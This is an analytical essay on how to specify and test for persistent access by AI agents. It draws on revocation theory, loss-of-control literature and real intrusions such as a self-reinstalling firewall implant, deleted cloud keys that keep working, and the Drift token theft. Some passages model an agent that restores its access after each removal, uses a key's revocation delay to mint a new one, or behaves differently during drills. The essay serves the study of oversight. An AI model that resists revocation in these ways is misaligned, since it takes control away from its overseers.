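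The fixed plan "delete the key, then end the session" empties the account if the account starts in any of the four states without the job. If the account starts in one of the four states with the job, it always ends at {K, J}, because the job replaces the key as soon as the overseers delete it. The states {J}, {S, J}, {K, J} and {S, K, J} are therefore persistent on the fixed-plan reading.

The best plan is to delete the job first and then whatever is left. It succeeds from all eight states and takes as many rounds as there are items, so a window of three rounds is always enough. With two rounds, only {S, K, J} is persistent. With one round, the three states with two items are persistent too. With no rounds, all seven non-empty states are persistent. These are exactly the states that the artifact test flags, so in this system the artifact test is equivalent to a survival test with a window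 of zero rounds.

The overseers don't need to look at the account if they have three rounds. Deleting the job, then the key, then the session always works, whether or not each is present. Observation helps them only when they have fewer rounds.

Suppose the agent itself reacts instead of the job, restoring one missing item at the end of each round if it still holds any item. We can find the revocable states by working backwards from the empty state. The overseers can force {S}, {K} and {J} into the empty state in one round, because removing the only item leaves the agent nothing to work with. They can't force any other state into one of these three, because if they remove one of two or three items, the agent restores one and has as many as before. So the four states with two or more items are persistent, however long the window.

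| What reacts | What the overseers do | Persistent states |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Delete the key, then end the session | 4: those that contain J |
| The job | Best plan, one item per round, three rounds | none |
| The agent | Best plan, one item per round, any window | 4: those with two or more items |
| The agent | Suspend the account, one round | none |

The two groups of four differ. {J} is only in the first, because the fixed plan never touches the job. {S, K} is only in the second, because without the job only an active agent would restore either item.

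Observation matters much more when the agent reacts. If the account holds one item and the overseers try to remove a different one, the agent adds a second item and the overseers lose their only chance. If they can't see which item is there, their best strategy is to pick one of the three at random, which works one time in three. Extra rounds don't help, unlike in the two-server search.

Suspension works because it removes everything at once, but the overseers would also succeed if they could remove any two items in the same round. From {S, K, J}, they would leave the agent with one item. The agent would restore a second, and they would remove both in the next round. Two rounds would be enough from every state. This matters when suspending the account would halt more legitimate work than the budget allows.

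### What exactly do the overseers revoke?

So far, removing an item has simply meant that the item is gone. Where users can pass on their rights to others, even the word "revoke" is ambiguous. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified the ways of revoking a right, starting from the methods that database systems already used. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain the three dimensions of this classification:

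- Propagation concerns those to whom the target has passed the right. A local revocation affects only the target, and a global one also affects everyone who depends on the target for the right.
- Dominance concerns rights that the target has received from others. A weak revocation leaves those in place. A strong one removes them too, if the people who granted them depend on the revoker.
- Resilience concerns what happens afterwards. After a plain deletion, someone else can grant the right again. A resilient revocation adds a standing ban that overrides new grants until someone lifts it.

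With two options on each dimension, there are eight kinds of revocation. Suppose a database's owner has given an agent and a colleague access, with the right to pass it on. The colleague has also given the agent access on the same terms, and the agent has passed access to a helper program. The owner then revokes the agent's access by deletion. The table applies the step-by-step definitions in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019).

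| Type of deletion | The agent | The helper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, local | keeps access through the colleague | keeps access |
| Weak, global | keeps access through the colleague | keeps access |
| Strong, local | loses access | keeps access, now directly from the owner |
| Strong, global | loses access | loses access |

In the third row, the system deletes the agent's grant to the helper and issues a new one in the owner's name. This rule makes sense when an employee moves to another post, since the people they gave access to may still need it. It makes much less sense for an agent that gives orders to its helper. If the agent can direct the helper, its control survives three of the four deletions, and after the fourth the colleague can still let it back in.

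A standing ban would stop the colleague from doing so, but only in a system where bans override grants. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum point out that where grants take precedence, a ban has no resilient effect and only takes rights away temporarily. Their program can also work backward from a desired outcome, such as one user losing a right while another keeps it, to find the revocations that would bring it about in a single step.

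*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes an operation that undoes a temporary ban and restores the earlier arrangement, which is possible because the ban deletes nothing. A reversible action does little harm if the overseers' suspicion turns out to be wrong, so they can use it when the potential harm from a mistaken permanent deletion would be unacceptable.

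The order of events can also matter. Cramer and Casini consider a user A who has given a right to both B and C. B is about to give C the same right, and A is about to carry out a strong global deletion against B. If A acts first, C keeps the right, but if B acts first, C loses it, including the grant that came directly from A. Cramer and Casini regard this as a flaw in the 2001 definitions and propose new ones that avoid it. But a verifier has to model the rules a system actually follows, including their flaws, or it may approve a plan that works only under the better rules.

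The classification covers only rights that someone granted through the system. A stolen password or a planted job doesn't appear in any chain of grants, and no type of revocation on the list would remove it.

### Persistence in the literature on loss of control

In writing on loss of control over AI, "persistence" has a related but wider meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, rank scenarios by severity and by persistence, which they define as the difficulty of interrupting the "harm trajectory". Interrupting it means both stopping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and stopping the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

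The survival test matches only the first part. If an agent sets off a spreading power failure and then loses all its access, its control is over even though the harm is still growing. An agent that holds a key nobody can revoke, but never uses it, has persistent access but has caused no harm. The narrower notion suits a specification meant to catch access before anyone misuses it, but damage that continues without the agent needs a separate rule.

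Persistence in Stix and colleagues' sense also comes in degrees, and it proved difficult to measure. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used this estimate as a proxy for persistence, reasoning that harms cost more when they take longer to interrupt. But they used the same estimate for severity, so their chart could not show a very damaging event that people can stop quickly, or a minor one that they can't stop at all.

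The survival test suggests a more direct scale: the smallest budget that makes a state revocable. For the small account with a reacting agent, revoking {K} takes one deletion and revoking {K, J} takes a suspension. If suspension is impossible and the overseers can remove only one item at a time, no budget is enough to revoke {K, J}. This scale loosely resembles the three degrees in the *Playbook*: events that are easy to contain, events that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and permanent events. However, the permanent events in the *Playbook* are on the scale of human extinction.

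A budget would also help with a disagreement that Stix and colleagues found between official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's live database against instructions arguably meets the code's definition but not the report's, because people easily regained control. The report's wording is close to the best-plan reading, with "path" in place of "plan", but it doesn't specify whether a path counts if it is possible but ruinously expensive. The survival test settles this by stating a budget.

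Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature, including the *Playbook*, never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Condition c is more permissive, because under it an agent that can change files has control even if it has no goal in doing so.

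Chin and colleagues' account of control fits the overseers better than the agent. They argue that control needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. In the survival test, these are the overseers' observations, their plan and their removal actions. Control also needs "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the ability to intervene often enough. The overseers who remove one item per round while the agent restores one have a complete loop, and they fail only because they lack requisite variety. Chin and colleagues let context determine what "reliably" means, and the threshold ε and the window are two ways to specify it.

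Chin and colleagues' definition and the survival test give different results when a session is sure to expire within the window. Under the definition, the overseers don't control the session's ending, because it will end whatever they do. The state still passes the survival test, and it should, because what matters for the specification is that the agent will lose access.

Chin and colleagues also insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The same is true of persistent access. A team that can only delete files may be unable to remove an agent from a rented server, while the company that owns the hardware can switch the machine off. The access is persistent relative to the team but not to the company, so a specification of persistent access has to name the overseers.

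## What do real intrusions show when the two tests disagree?

In one recent intrusion, removing the intruder depended on the overseers' ability to cut a machine's power. In April 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reported on FIRESTARTER, an implant that intruders had placed in Cisco firewalls. An implant is a hidden program that gives intruders remote control. Neither restarting an infected firewall nor installing the security updates that Cisco released in September 2025 removed FIRESTARTER, but pulling out the power cord did.

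### An implant that reinstalls itself during shutdown

Most implants survive a restart because they leave something on the disk, such as an extra entry in the list of programs that the machine runs when it starts. A check for access artifacts is good at finding such entries. FIRESTARTER has no entry there most of the time. Cisco Talos describes a cycle with three stages:

1. While the firewall is running, the implant exists only in memory. The startup list is in its original form and the disk holds no copy of the implant.
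2. When someone restarts the firewall in the normal way, the system first notifies its programs so that they can finish what they are doing. On this notice, the implant saves a copy of itself to disk and adds the copy to the startup list.
3. As the firewall starts again, it runs the copy. The implant loads itself into memory, restores the original startup list and deletes the copy.

According to CISA's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), the implant gives the restored list its old timestamp. If the power is cut suddenly, the implant gets no warning, so it saves nothing and disappears when the memory clears. The table shows what this means for a check that reads only the disk.

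| State of the firewall | Disk check | After a normal restart | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant running, no restart under way | passes | implant returns | implant gone |
| Implant has saved itself, shutdown under way | flags | implant returns | implant probably returns |
| No implant | passes | clean | clean |

In the middle row, the disk check now works, but cutting the power probably no longer does, because the copy is already on the disk. This would explain why CISA tells owners to unplug the firewall while it is running and warns that switching it off is not enough.

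The only confirmed victim CISA describes is a US federal agency. Intruders installed the implant on the agency's firewall before 25 September 2025. The agency then applied Cisco's updates, which closed the flaws the intruders had probably used to get in, but in March 2026 they came back through the implant without needing those flaws. CISA's monitoring picked up suspicious connections from the firewall, and an investigation of the device found the implant.

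Cisco has published a quicker check that looks for a running process with a particular name. It can miss an intrusion because the intruders can change the name, and it can give a false alarm when a legitimate process with the same name gets stuck and shows up in the results.

A defender of the artifact test could add "unrecognised code in the memory of a privileged process" to the catalogue. That entry would cover both FIRESTARTER and LINE VIPER, another implant that the intruders used on the same firewall. They had to deploy LINE VIPER again in March 2026, presumably because it had not lasted on its own. The two programs differ in what they do when the system signals a shutdown, and a catalogue of types doesn't record that difference.

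### Dispositions that appear when someone tests them

Philosophers studied this pattern long before the implant existed, in their work on dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when struck. The obvious analysis is a conditional, which says that a thing has the disposition if it would respond that way when given the stimulus.

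In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin attacked the obvious analysis, that a wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. He imagined a machine called an electro-fink, which is connected to a dead wire and instantly makes it live when a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true even though the wire is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so that the conditional is false even though the wire is live.

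In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis accepted the objection and gave an example of the second kind. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is as fragile as any other from the same factory, but it would not break if struck. Lewis repaired the analysis by holding the thing's present nature fixed. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property such that, if the glass were struck and kept that property for long enough, the blow and the property would together cause it to break.

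By Lewis's standard, the disk of an infected firewall is not disposed to start the implant, because nothing unusual would run if the disk kept its present contents through a restart. The disk check is therefore right about the disk. But overseers who restart the firewall can't hold the disk's contents fixed, and they need to know what would actually happen. The survival test is a simple conditional about what would happen, so finkish cases are not counterexamples to it, even if such a conditional fails as an analysis of dispositions.

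Real intrusions show why nobody can evaluate the revocation test by inspecting the present state alone. A complete description of that state includes the firewall's memory, and therefore the implant, but a verifier also needs the rules by which the state changes, including the changes that a removal attempt triggers.

### Putting the reaction into the model

The survival test handles this through the agent's response, β. One possible response is to save a copy on notice of a shutdown. A verifier that includes this response will reject "install the update and restart" as a way to clear the firewall. It can accept cutting the power, because the implant then gets no notice and so has no chance to save a copy.

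The model also has to represent a restart as at least two steps, the notice and the loss of memory, with a move for the agent in between. In the small account, the job reacted after the overseers removed an item. If a verifier modelled the firewall in the same way, the restart would erase the implant from memory before it could react, and the verifier would pass a state that it should have flagged.

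But the model has to include a program's response to a notice before anyone has seen that response. Cisco calls FIRESTARTER's mechanism previously unknown. In September 2025, a verifier whose model covered only known implants would have approved the update and restart, the same mistake the agency made. Under a more cautious model, any untrusted program can respond to a notice by doing whatever its privileges allow. That model would have caught FIRESTARTER, but it would also treat a restart as useless against any unexplained program that can edit the startup list, including the many that a restart would have cleared.

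Attempting removal doesn't settle the matter either. An infected firewall's disk looks just as clean after a normal restart as it did before. Drills have a further weakness if the agent can recognise them, because it could give up its access during a drill and keep it during a real removal. That behaviour is easy to model, but no number of successful drills shows that a particular agent lacks it. An agent that always gave up its access when someone tried to remove it would be harmless in this respect, since its access would be revocable.

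### Removing the implant and removing the intruder

LINE VIPER gave the intruders access to the firewall's whole configuration, including administrators' credentials and private keys. The intruders could therefore keep some control after losing the implant. Cisco advises owners of compromised devices to replace all passwords, certificates and keys.

A full revocation plan thus has to close the original flaws, clear the implant and replace the credentials, in that order. If the owner clears the implant first, the intruders can use the flaws to get back in. If the owner replaces the credentials while the implant is running, the intruders may simply read the new ones. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, ordered providers to install the updates and then unplug their firewalls, even those that showed no sign of compromise. Providers had until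 29 April, six days after the announcement. Such a plan works whether or not the implant is present, much as the overseers of the small account could delete the job, the key and the session without first checking for them.

Official sources disagree about which removal actions work. According to CISA, unplugging the firewall is the only way to remove the implant's persistence. Cisco warns that cutting the power can corrupt the disk, and recommends erasing the firewall and reinstalling its software instead. Cisco Talos says that on some configurations, an administrator can forcibly kill the implant and then restart the firewall. The disagreement affects the verdict because an administrator who can log in to the firewall but can't reach the hardware may be able to remove the implant according to Talos, but not according to CISA.

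Cutting the power also erases the computer's memory, which holds the best evidence. CISA therefore told federal agencies to copy the memory first and wait for its advice before unplugging anything. An overseer who cuts the power immediately may never learn whether an intruder was there, or what else the intruder took.

### A deleted key that still works

In the firewall case, the means of surviving a restart did not exist until the restart began. In another recent case, the access artifact existed all along, but the record that overseers would check no longer listed it.

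Google API keys are credentials that let programs use Google's services, such as Maps or the Gemini AI models. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, by Leon at the security company Aikido, measured how long a key remains valid after its owner deletes it. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon's team created a new key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests per second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes.

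After deletion, keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes. Access didn't fade steadily. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Meanwhile, Google's console no longer showed the key, and Google told users in the deletion dialog that it could no longer be used.

The cause is a design called eventual consistency, in which a change spreads gradually across a provider's servers. Until the change reaches all of them, some servers reject the key and others accept it, so an intruder can keep sending requests until one reaches a server that still accepts it. In a second experiment, Leon sent requests from three regions at once. Over the whole period in which the key still worked, the median success rate was about 49% from machines in the United States and Europe but 22% from a machine in Asia.

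The delay depends heavily on the type of credential. A newer kind of Gemini key stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys, which belong to programs instead of people, stopped after about 5 seconds. Google closed the report without planning a change. As Leon understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security issue.

An artifact test that read Google's list of keys would pass the account as soon as someone deleted the key, and that result would be wrong for several minutes. A defender of the artifact definition could fairly blame the inspection rather than the definition, because the key still existed in the servers' working copies. This defense is stronger here than for the firewall, whose startup entry did not exist anywhere until the shutdown began. But a customer can't inspect Google's servers, so a verifier working for the customer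 would need a model of how deletion takes effect over time.

### Do a few minutes count as persistence?

The result of the survival test depends on the revocation window that the specification sets. The key's access was persistent in all ten trials with a five-minute window and in none with a 30-minute window, which is how long Leon advises people to assume that a deleted key still works.

Ten trials don't establish an upper limit, though. If the delays in past and future trials come from the same distribution, the chance that the next delay exceeds the longest of the first ten is 1/11, or about 9%. Bringing this chance down to 1% would take 99 trials. The extra seven minutes in the 30-minute rule make a longer delay less of a worry, but we can't tell from the data by how much. Leon also notes that an attacker who sent requests faster might have seen longer delays.

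What the agent can do with the key before it stops working matters more. If the key only lets the agent read certain files, waiting is enough to end its access, though the agent may do serious damage by copying those files in the meantime. Waiting is not enough if the agent can use the key to create a new one before the old one stops working.

Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted access keys on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, kept working for about four seconds and could be used to create new credentials during that time. AWS's documentation page *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes to users and their permissions may not take effect everywhere at once, and advises customers to verify that a change has spread before relying on it.

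Without a delay in revocation, the overseers could clear any state of the small account that had a single item, even when the agent reacted to removals. Suppose now that a deleted key keeps working for four seconds and that the agent needs one second to make another. When the overseers delete K, the agent uses it to create a second key, and once K stops working the account again contains one working key. The agent can do this after every deletion, so the delay makes the state {K} persistent for every length of window.

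A key that can create credentials and keeps working for four seconds after revocation may be more dangerous in this respect than one that can't create them but keeps working for 23 minutes. If a key can create credentials, overseers should first remove that power or suspend the whole account. These changes may also take effect late, but a suspension that covers new keys will eventually disable them too, unless the agent uses the delay to undo the suspension or move to another account. Deletion may also be reversible. Google's console lets users restore deleted credentials, and an agent with enough rights in the project might do the same.

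### Many tokens, one revocation

The two tests disagree in the opposite way when an agent holds many artifacts that the overseers can easily disable. The theft of access tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company, is a nearly clean example.

Salesloft's product Drift puts an AI chat assistant on companies' websites and connects it to their other software, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. It connected through OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. Intruders stole the tokens and, between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025, used them to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report for Google's threat intelligence group. Google estimated that the theft may have exposed more than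 700 organisations, according to *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (The Hacker News, 2026).

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. A refresh token can obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, so it plays the same role as the scheduled job in the small account. If the companies had revoked only the access tokens, the intruders could have used the refresh tokens to get new ones. Salesloft later replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, this invalidated the affected OAuth tokens and stopped the intruders from using them to return.

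An artifact test would have flagged every affected organisation, and the number of tokens would have made the clean-up look enormous. Under the survival test, access to Salesforce through Drift would have counted as revocable, because two companies could disable all the tokens centrally. The intruders' access by this route depended on those tokens, which is better evidence that revocation ended the theft than the dates are. The dates don't prove it, because investigators could say only that the theft lasted until at least 18 August.

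The revocation didn't end the intruders' access by other routes. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens only after this discovery. Some customers had connected Drift to other software with API keys that they managed themselves, and Salesloft could only urge them to revoke these. Clari/Salesloft dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline, which suggests that the intruders still had some access to Drift's own systems after 20 August. Drift stayed offline until 16 September, so this more thorough action left its customers without the service for 11 days.

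The stolen data also contained new means of access. Larsen and colleagues judged that the intruders mainly wanted to collect credentials, and saw them searching the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Customers learned of the theft late. Salesloft's 20 August notice asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google issued a public warning six days later.

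Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the affected customers, searched the stolen data for this second set of credentials and found 104 of its own API tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. These tokens are the clearest false alarms in the incident, because Cloudflare had issued them itself and could disable every one.

Other customers seem to have been slower. Cory Michal, a security executive at AppOmni, said in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that revoking the tokens cut off the first path but that other stolen secrets remained valid until each customer replaced them. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach in January 2026, and the news site BleepingComputer found that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts. Whether the revocation succeeded therefore depends on which effects count as control,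 because it ended the attackers' ability to read Salesforce records through Drift but not their ability to get into customers' other systems.

A similar theft in June 2026 gives some support to the artifact test. Intruders entered the systems of Klue, a market intelligence company, with a long-unused API credential created for an abandoned prototype. They then planted code that collected customers' tokens, as Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports. Klue could presumably have disabled the credential at any time, so access through it would have passed as revocable under a survival test. An inventory of credentials might have prompted someone to delete it. A survival test can establish that overseers are able to end the access, but they also need to know that they have a reason to do so.

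### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that the artifact test checks what an overseer would normally inspect, which is the disk for the firewall and the provider's list of keys for the cloud account. It also assumes that an agent holds every secret it has had a chance to read.

| Case | Artifact test | Survival test |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall implant between restarts; overseers can only update and restart | passes | persistent |
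| Same implant; overseers can also cut the power | passes | revocable |
| Deleted Google key; window of 5 minutes | passes | persistent |
| Deleted Google key that can't create credentials; window of 30 minutes | passes | revocable, judging by ten trials |
| Deleted key that can create a new key before it stops working; overseers can only delete keys | passes until the new key appears | persistent for any window |
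| Drift's tokens for Salesforce; Salesloft and Salesforce can revoke them centrally | flags | revocable |
| Other companies' credentials found in the stolen data; only Salesloft and Salesforce can act | flags | persistent |
| Cloudflare's 104 tokens; Cloudflare can replace them | flags | revocable |
| Klue's forgotten credential; Klue can disable it | flags | revocable |

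## How should saved sessions and other borderline cases be classified?

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and carries out tasks such as booking appointments. Since 25 August 2026, users have been able to sign it in to websites, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user types the password into a form whose contents the model can't see. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser may then keep the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data.

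The user asked for this and the agent did nothing wrong, but the agent now has access that lasts beyond the occasion when it was obtained. To classify the case, we need to know how a session ends.

### Cookies and tokens

After a user signs in, a website usually gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. Anyone with the cookie can get in without the password or a second factor. Clearing the browser's data deletes its copy of the cookie, but a copy stored elsewhere keeps working unless the website also ends the session.

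Other programs often hold a short-lived access token and a refresh token that renews it instead, as Drift did. In Microsoft Entra ID, a service that signs users in to their organisation's applications, access tokens last one hour by default. According to Microsoft, refresh tokens last 24 hours in some web applications and 90 days elsewhere, but each use produces a new one. An agent that has a 90-day refresh token and works every week could therefore stay signed in until someone revokes its access.

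Someone who signs in to a web application through Entra may receive two cookies, one from Entra and one from the application. The table, based on Microsoft documentation, shows what the overseers' main removal actions do to each item.

| Item | User changes password | Sign-out everywhere | Account disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra cookie or refresh token | ends in some cases | ends | can't obtain new tokens |
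| Access token | usually works until it expires | usually works until it expires | usually works until it expires |
| Application's own cookie | depends on the application | depends on the application | works until it expires, unless the application ends it sooner |

Changing the password ends only the Entra cookies and refresh tokens that came from signing in with a password. Those that came from a passkey, for example, stay valid. So do refresh tokens held by "confidential clients", applications that can keep a secret, typically because they run on a server. A hosted agent may well connect to someone's mailbox this way, in which case changing the password would leave the agent connected.

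The effect of an administrator's password reset even depends on the console used. A reset in the Entra admin center revokes confidential clients' tokens, but a reset in the Azure portal doesn't. A world model with a single "reset password" action would be inaccurate for one of them.

The table includes "usually" because some services support a faster mechanism, continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies a service directly that an account has been disabled or its password changed. Microsoft warns that this can take up to 15 minutes. In *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), the security company ERNW tested 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported it. Access ended within a few seconds to about five minutes in the four services ERNW timed, but it took only three measurements for each combination of service and event. According to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft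 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077*, access tokens can't be revoked at all, which is still the safer assumption for most services.

Microsoft lets tokens covered by fast revocation last up to 28 hours, reasoning that expiry matters less when a service can reject a token early. If the revocation notification fails, the agent may keep its access for much longer than an hour.

### Is the saved session persistent?

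The plain artifact test flags the session because sessions are in the catalogue. The baseline variant, more strangely, can classify the same session differently from one day to the next. If the user signs the agent in halfway through Monday's task, the test flags the session as new, but on Tuesday the session passes because it is part of the baseline.

Under the survival test, whether a saved session is persistent depends on the service. Suppose the overseers administer a company's Entra accounts, the revocation window is two hours, and the agent has a saved session with the company's email service. The overseers sign the account out everywhere, which revokes the refresh token, and the last access token expires within about an hour. The session is revocable, provided the agent can't use that hour to create another way in, as it could with some of the deleted cloud keys. If the window were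 ten minutes, the same session would be persistent unless fast revocation worked.

Suppose the session is with an expenses application that issues its own 30-day cookie and never checks with Entra again. If the overseers can't end sessions inside the application, the cookie keeps working until it expires, whatever they do, and the access is persistent for any window shorter than 30 days. For the application's owner, the access is revocable, because the owner can cancel the session.

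Guest accounts raise the same question of who the overseers are. Companies often invite people from other organisations to use their systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, only the guest's home organisation can revoke the guest's refresh tokens. The host can still block the guest's account, but a revocation plan that relied on signing the guest out everywhere would need the home organisation's help.

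### Authorisation is a separate question

The user's approval of the saved session doesn't rule out persistent access, because it has no effect on how hard the session is to end. Permission from someone entitled to give it makes a session authorised, but on the survival test, whether the session is persistent depends on what the overseers can do.

Security analysts use "persistence" for intruders and would never apply it to an employee's account, because they already assume that the access they are describing is unwanted. A verifier can't assume this, and approved access can become unwanted later. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. They treat an item's authority to influence an action separately from whether people can undo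 its effects.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) connects the two questions more closely by making revocability a condition of valid authorisation. It argues that delegation without effective revocation begins to resemble handing over the account. This is a sensible policy, but a verifier applying it would still have to check for approval and revocability separately, since either can be present without the other.

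| Access | Example | Artifact test | Survival test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised and revocable | a session the user saved, on a service where sign-out works | flags | passes |
| Authorised but not revocable | a session the user saved, in an application where the overseers can't end it | flags | flags |
| Unauthorised but revocable | a key the agent created against instructions, which the overseers can delete | flags | passes |
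| Neither | a job the agent planted on a server whose administrator password the overseers have lost | flags | flags |

Most overseers would want to permit only the first of these. The artifact test can't distinguish it from the others because it flags all four. The survival test permits it but also permits the forbidden key, so a specification that uses this test needs a separate rule against unauthorised access.

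### Repairing the artifact test with approvals

An allow-list of approved items would let the artifact test ignore the saved session and still flag the forbidden key. But the test would also ignore an approved session that nobody can end, and items can stay on the list after the reason for approving them has gone.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this second problem in coding agents. In one example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to a program and needs to edit a second file for part of the job. A fixed allow-list would let the agent edit that file for the whole run. Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, grants access to the file when the agent needs it and withdraws that access once the relevant tests pass.

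Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. The comparison version allowed all ten attempts to reuse a grant after its purpose had ended, and PORTICO rejected all ten. That result follows almost directly from the design. Both systems completed the tasks equally well, which is more informative because it suggests that withdrawing access need not hinder the work. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents attempt such reuse in practice.

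An approved credential can also be misused within a single task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a purchase that times out. The agent doesn't know whether the order went through, so it tries again and may buy a second item. The credential is valid both times, but the user authorised only one purchase.

Access can also grow while the approval stays the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. An allow-list that names only the agent or its session would not show this change. The list has to specify what each item allows, and any addition should require new approval.

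A stricter fix also requires approved access to be revocable. The specification would forbid a state if it contains an unapproved artifact or if the agent's access is persistent under the survival test. This rules out an approved session that nobody can end, but it requires a model of the overseers, which the artifact test was meant to avoid.

Even this rule doesn't prevent lingering access, because overseers may never revoke it, as with Klue's forgotten credential. Approvals therefore also need to expire, for example when the task is complete. Santos-Grueiro requires a new trusted event, such as human approval, before PORTICO renews a grant, so the agent can't renew one just by asking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a great deal before a time limit expires. For example, a limit of 20 operations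 would cap the damage even if revocation came late.

### Cases that need a decision

Overseers can test whether sign-out works on a particular service. Other cases stay unsettled even when everyone agrees on the facts, because the definition leaves open what counts as control or who counts as an overseer.

| Case | Artifact test | Survival test |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly job the user asked for | flags | passes if the overseers can stop the job and any work it has started |
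| Emergency administrator account that the agent can use | flags | flags, unless the overseers can disable it before the agent stops them |
| Memorised password | flags if the agent's memory is part of the state | passes if changing the password ends the access |
| Knowledge of an unpatched flaw | passes | passes if the overseers can close the flaw or isolate the machine in time |
| Copy of data or code outside the system | passes | depends on which effects count as control |
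| Person willing to restore access | passes | depends on whose decisions count as the overseers' |

### A nightly job the user asked for

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can schedule tasks that repeat or start when an event occurs, and these tasks can use the user's connected apps and browser. If a user schedules a nightly update to a sales report, an artifact test whose catalogue includes scheduled jobs will flag the task even though the user wanted it.

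Deleting the job prevents future runs, but work from earlier runs may continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a worker program that serves two separately authorised projects. One project has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The project's overseers cancel the task, revoke its token and see its process exit. But the message is still in the queue, so the worker can pick it up and complete the reservation. Deleting the worker instead would also stop the other project.

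Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the first project's authority and setting up a barrier at every service that could act on it. The worker may continue only with work that the second project authorises independently. In their tests, three runs without barriers accepted an already scheduled action after the attempt to stop it, while two runs with barriers rejected it. Their method also has a third verdict, "indeterminate", for services that can't supply the necessary evidence. A specification has to say in advance how to treat that verdict, and the cautious choice is to count it as persistent.

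Removing the agent may start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Overseers must disable that program before they stop the agent.

Anyone applying the artifact test must decide whether to exempt jobs that users request. The survival test instead requires deciding whether the agent still controls a job that runs without it. A reasonable rule is to count a job as persistent access if it restarts the agent, takes instructions from it or pursues a task it chose, but not if it is a fixed backup script that the user specified.

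### An emergency administrator account

Organisations keep emergency accounts in case their normal administrators can't sign in. Microsoft recommends at least two, with a permanent administrator role and credentials that never expire. The organisation should exempt them from policies that block sign-in, set an alert for every use, and test them at least every 90 days.

These accounts are meant to keep working through most events that end ordinary access. But neither test should flag them as long as only the overseers can use them, because both tests concern the agent's access. They are an advantage under the survival test, since the overseers can use them to remove the agent's access when their normal accounts don't work.

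The difficult case is an agent that repairs systems at night and needs an emergency account during an outage. An allow-list would approve this access. The survival test would require overseers to have another account with the same powers and to use it before the agent disabled it. More data about outages could show how useful the agent would be, but not whether that benefit justifies the risk. Emergency accounts are usually exempted to keep overseers from being locked out, but that reason doesn't apply here because an agent with the account could lock them out.

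### Passwords and flaws the agent knows about

Revoking a permission doesn't erase what the agent has learned. In PORTICO, a file's name can stay in the agent's conversation after the agent loses access to the file. Santos-Grueiro counts the authority as gone if every attempt to use the file would fail without a new grant.

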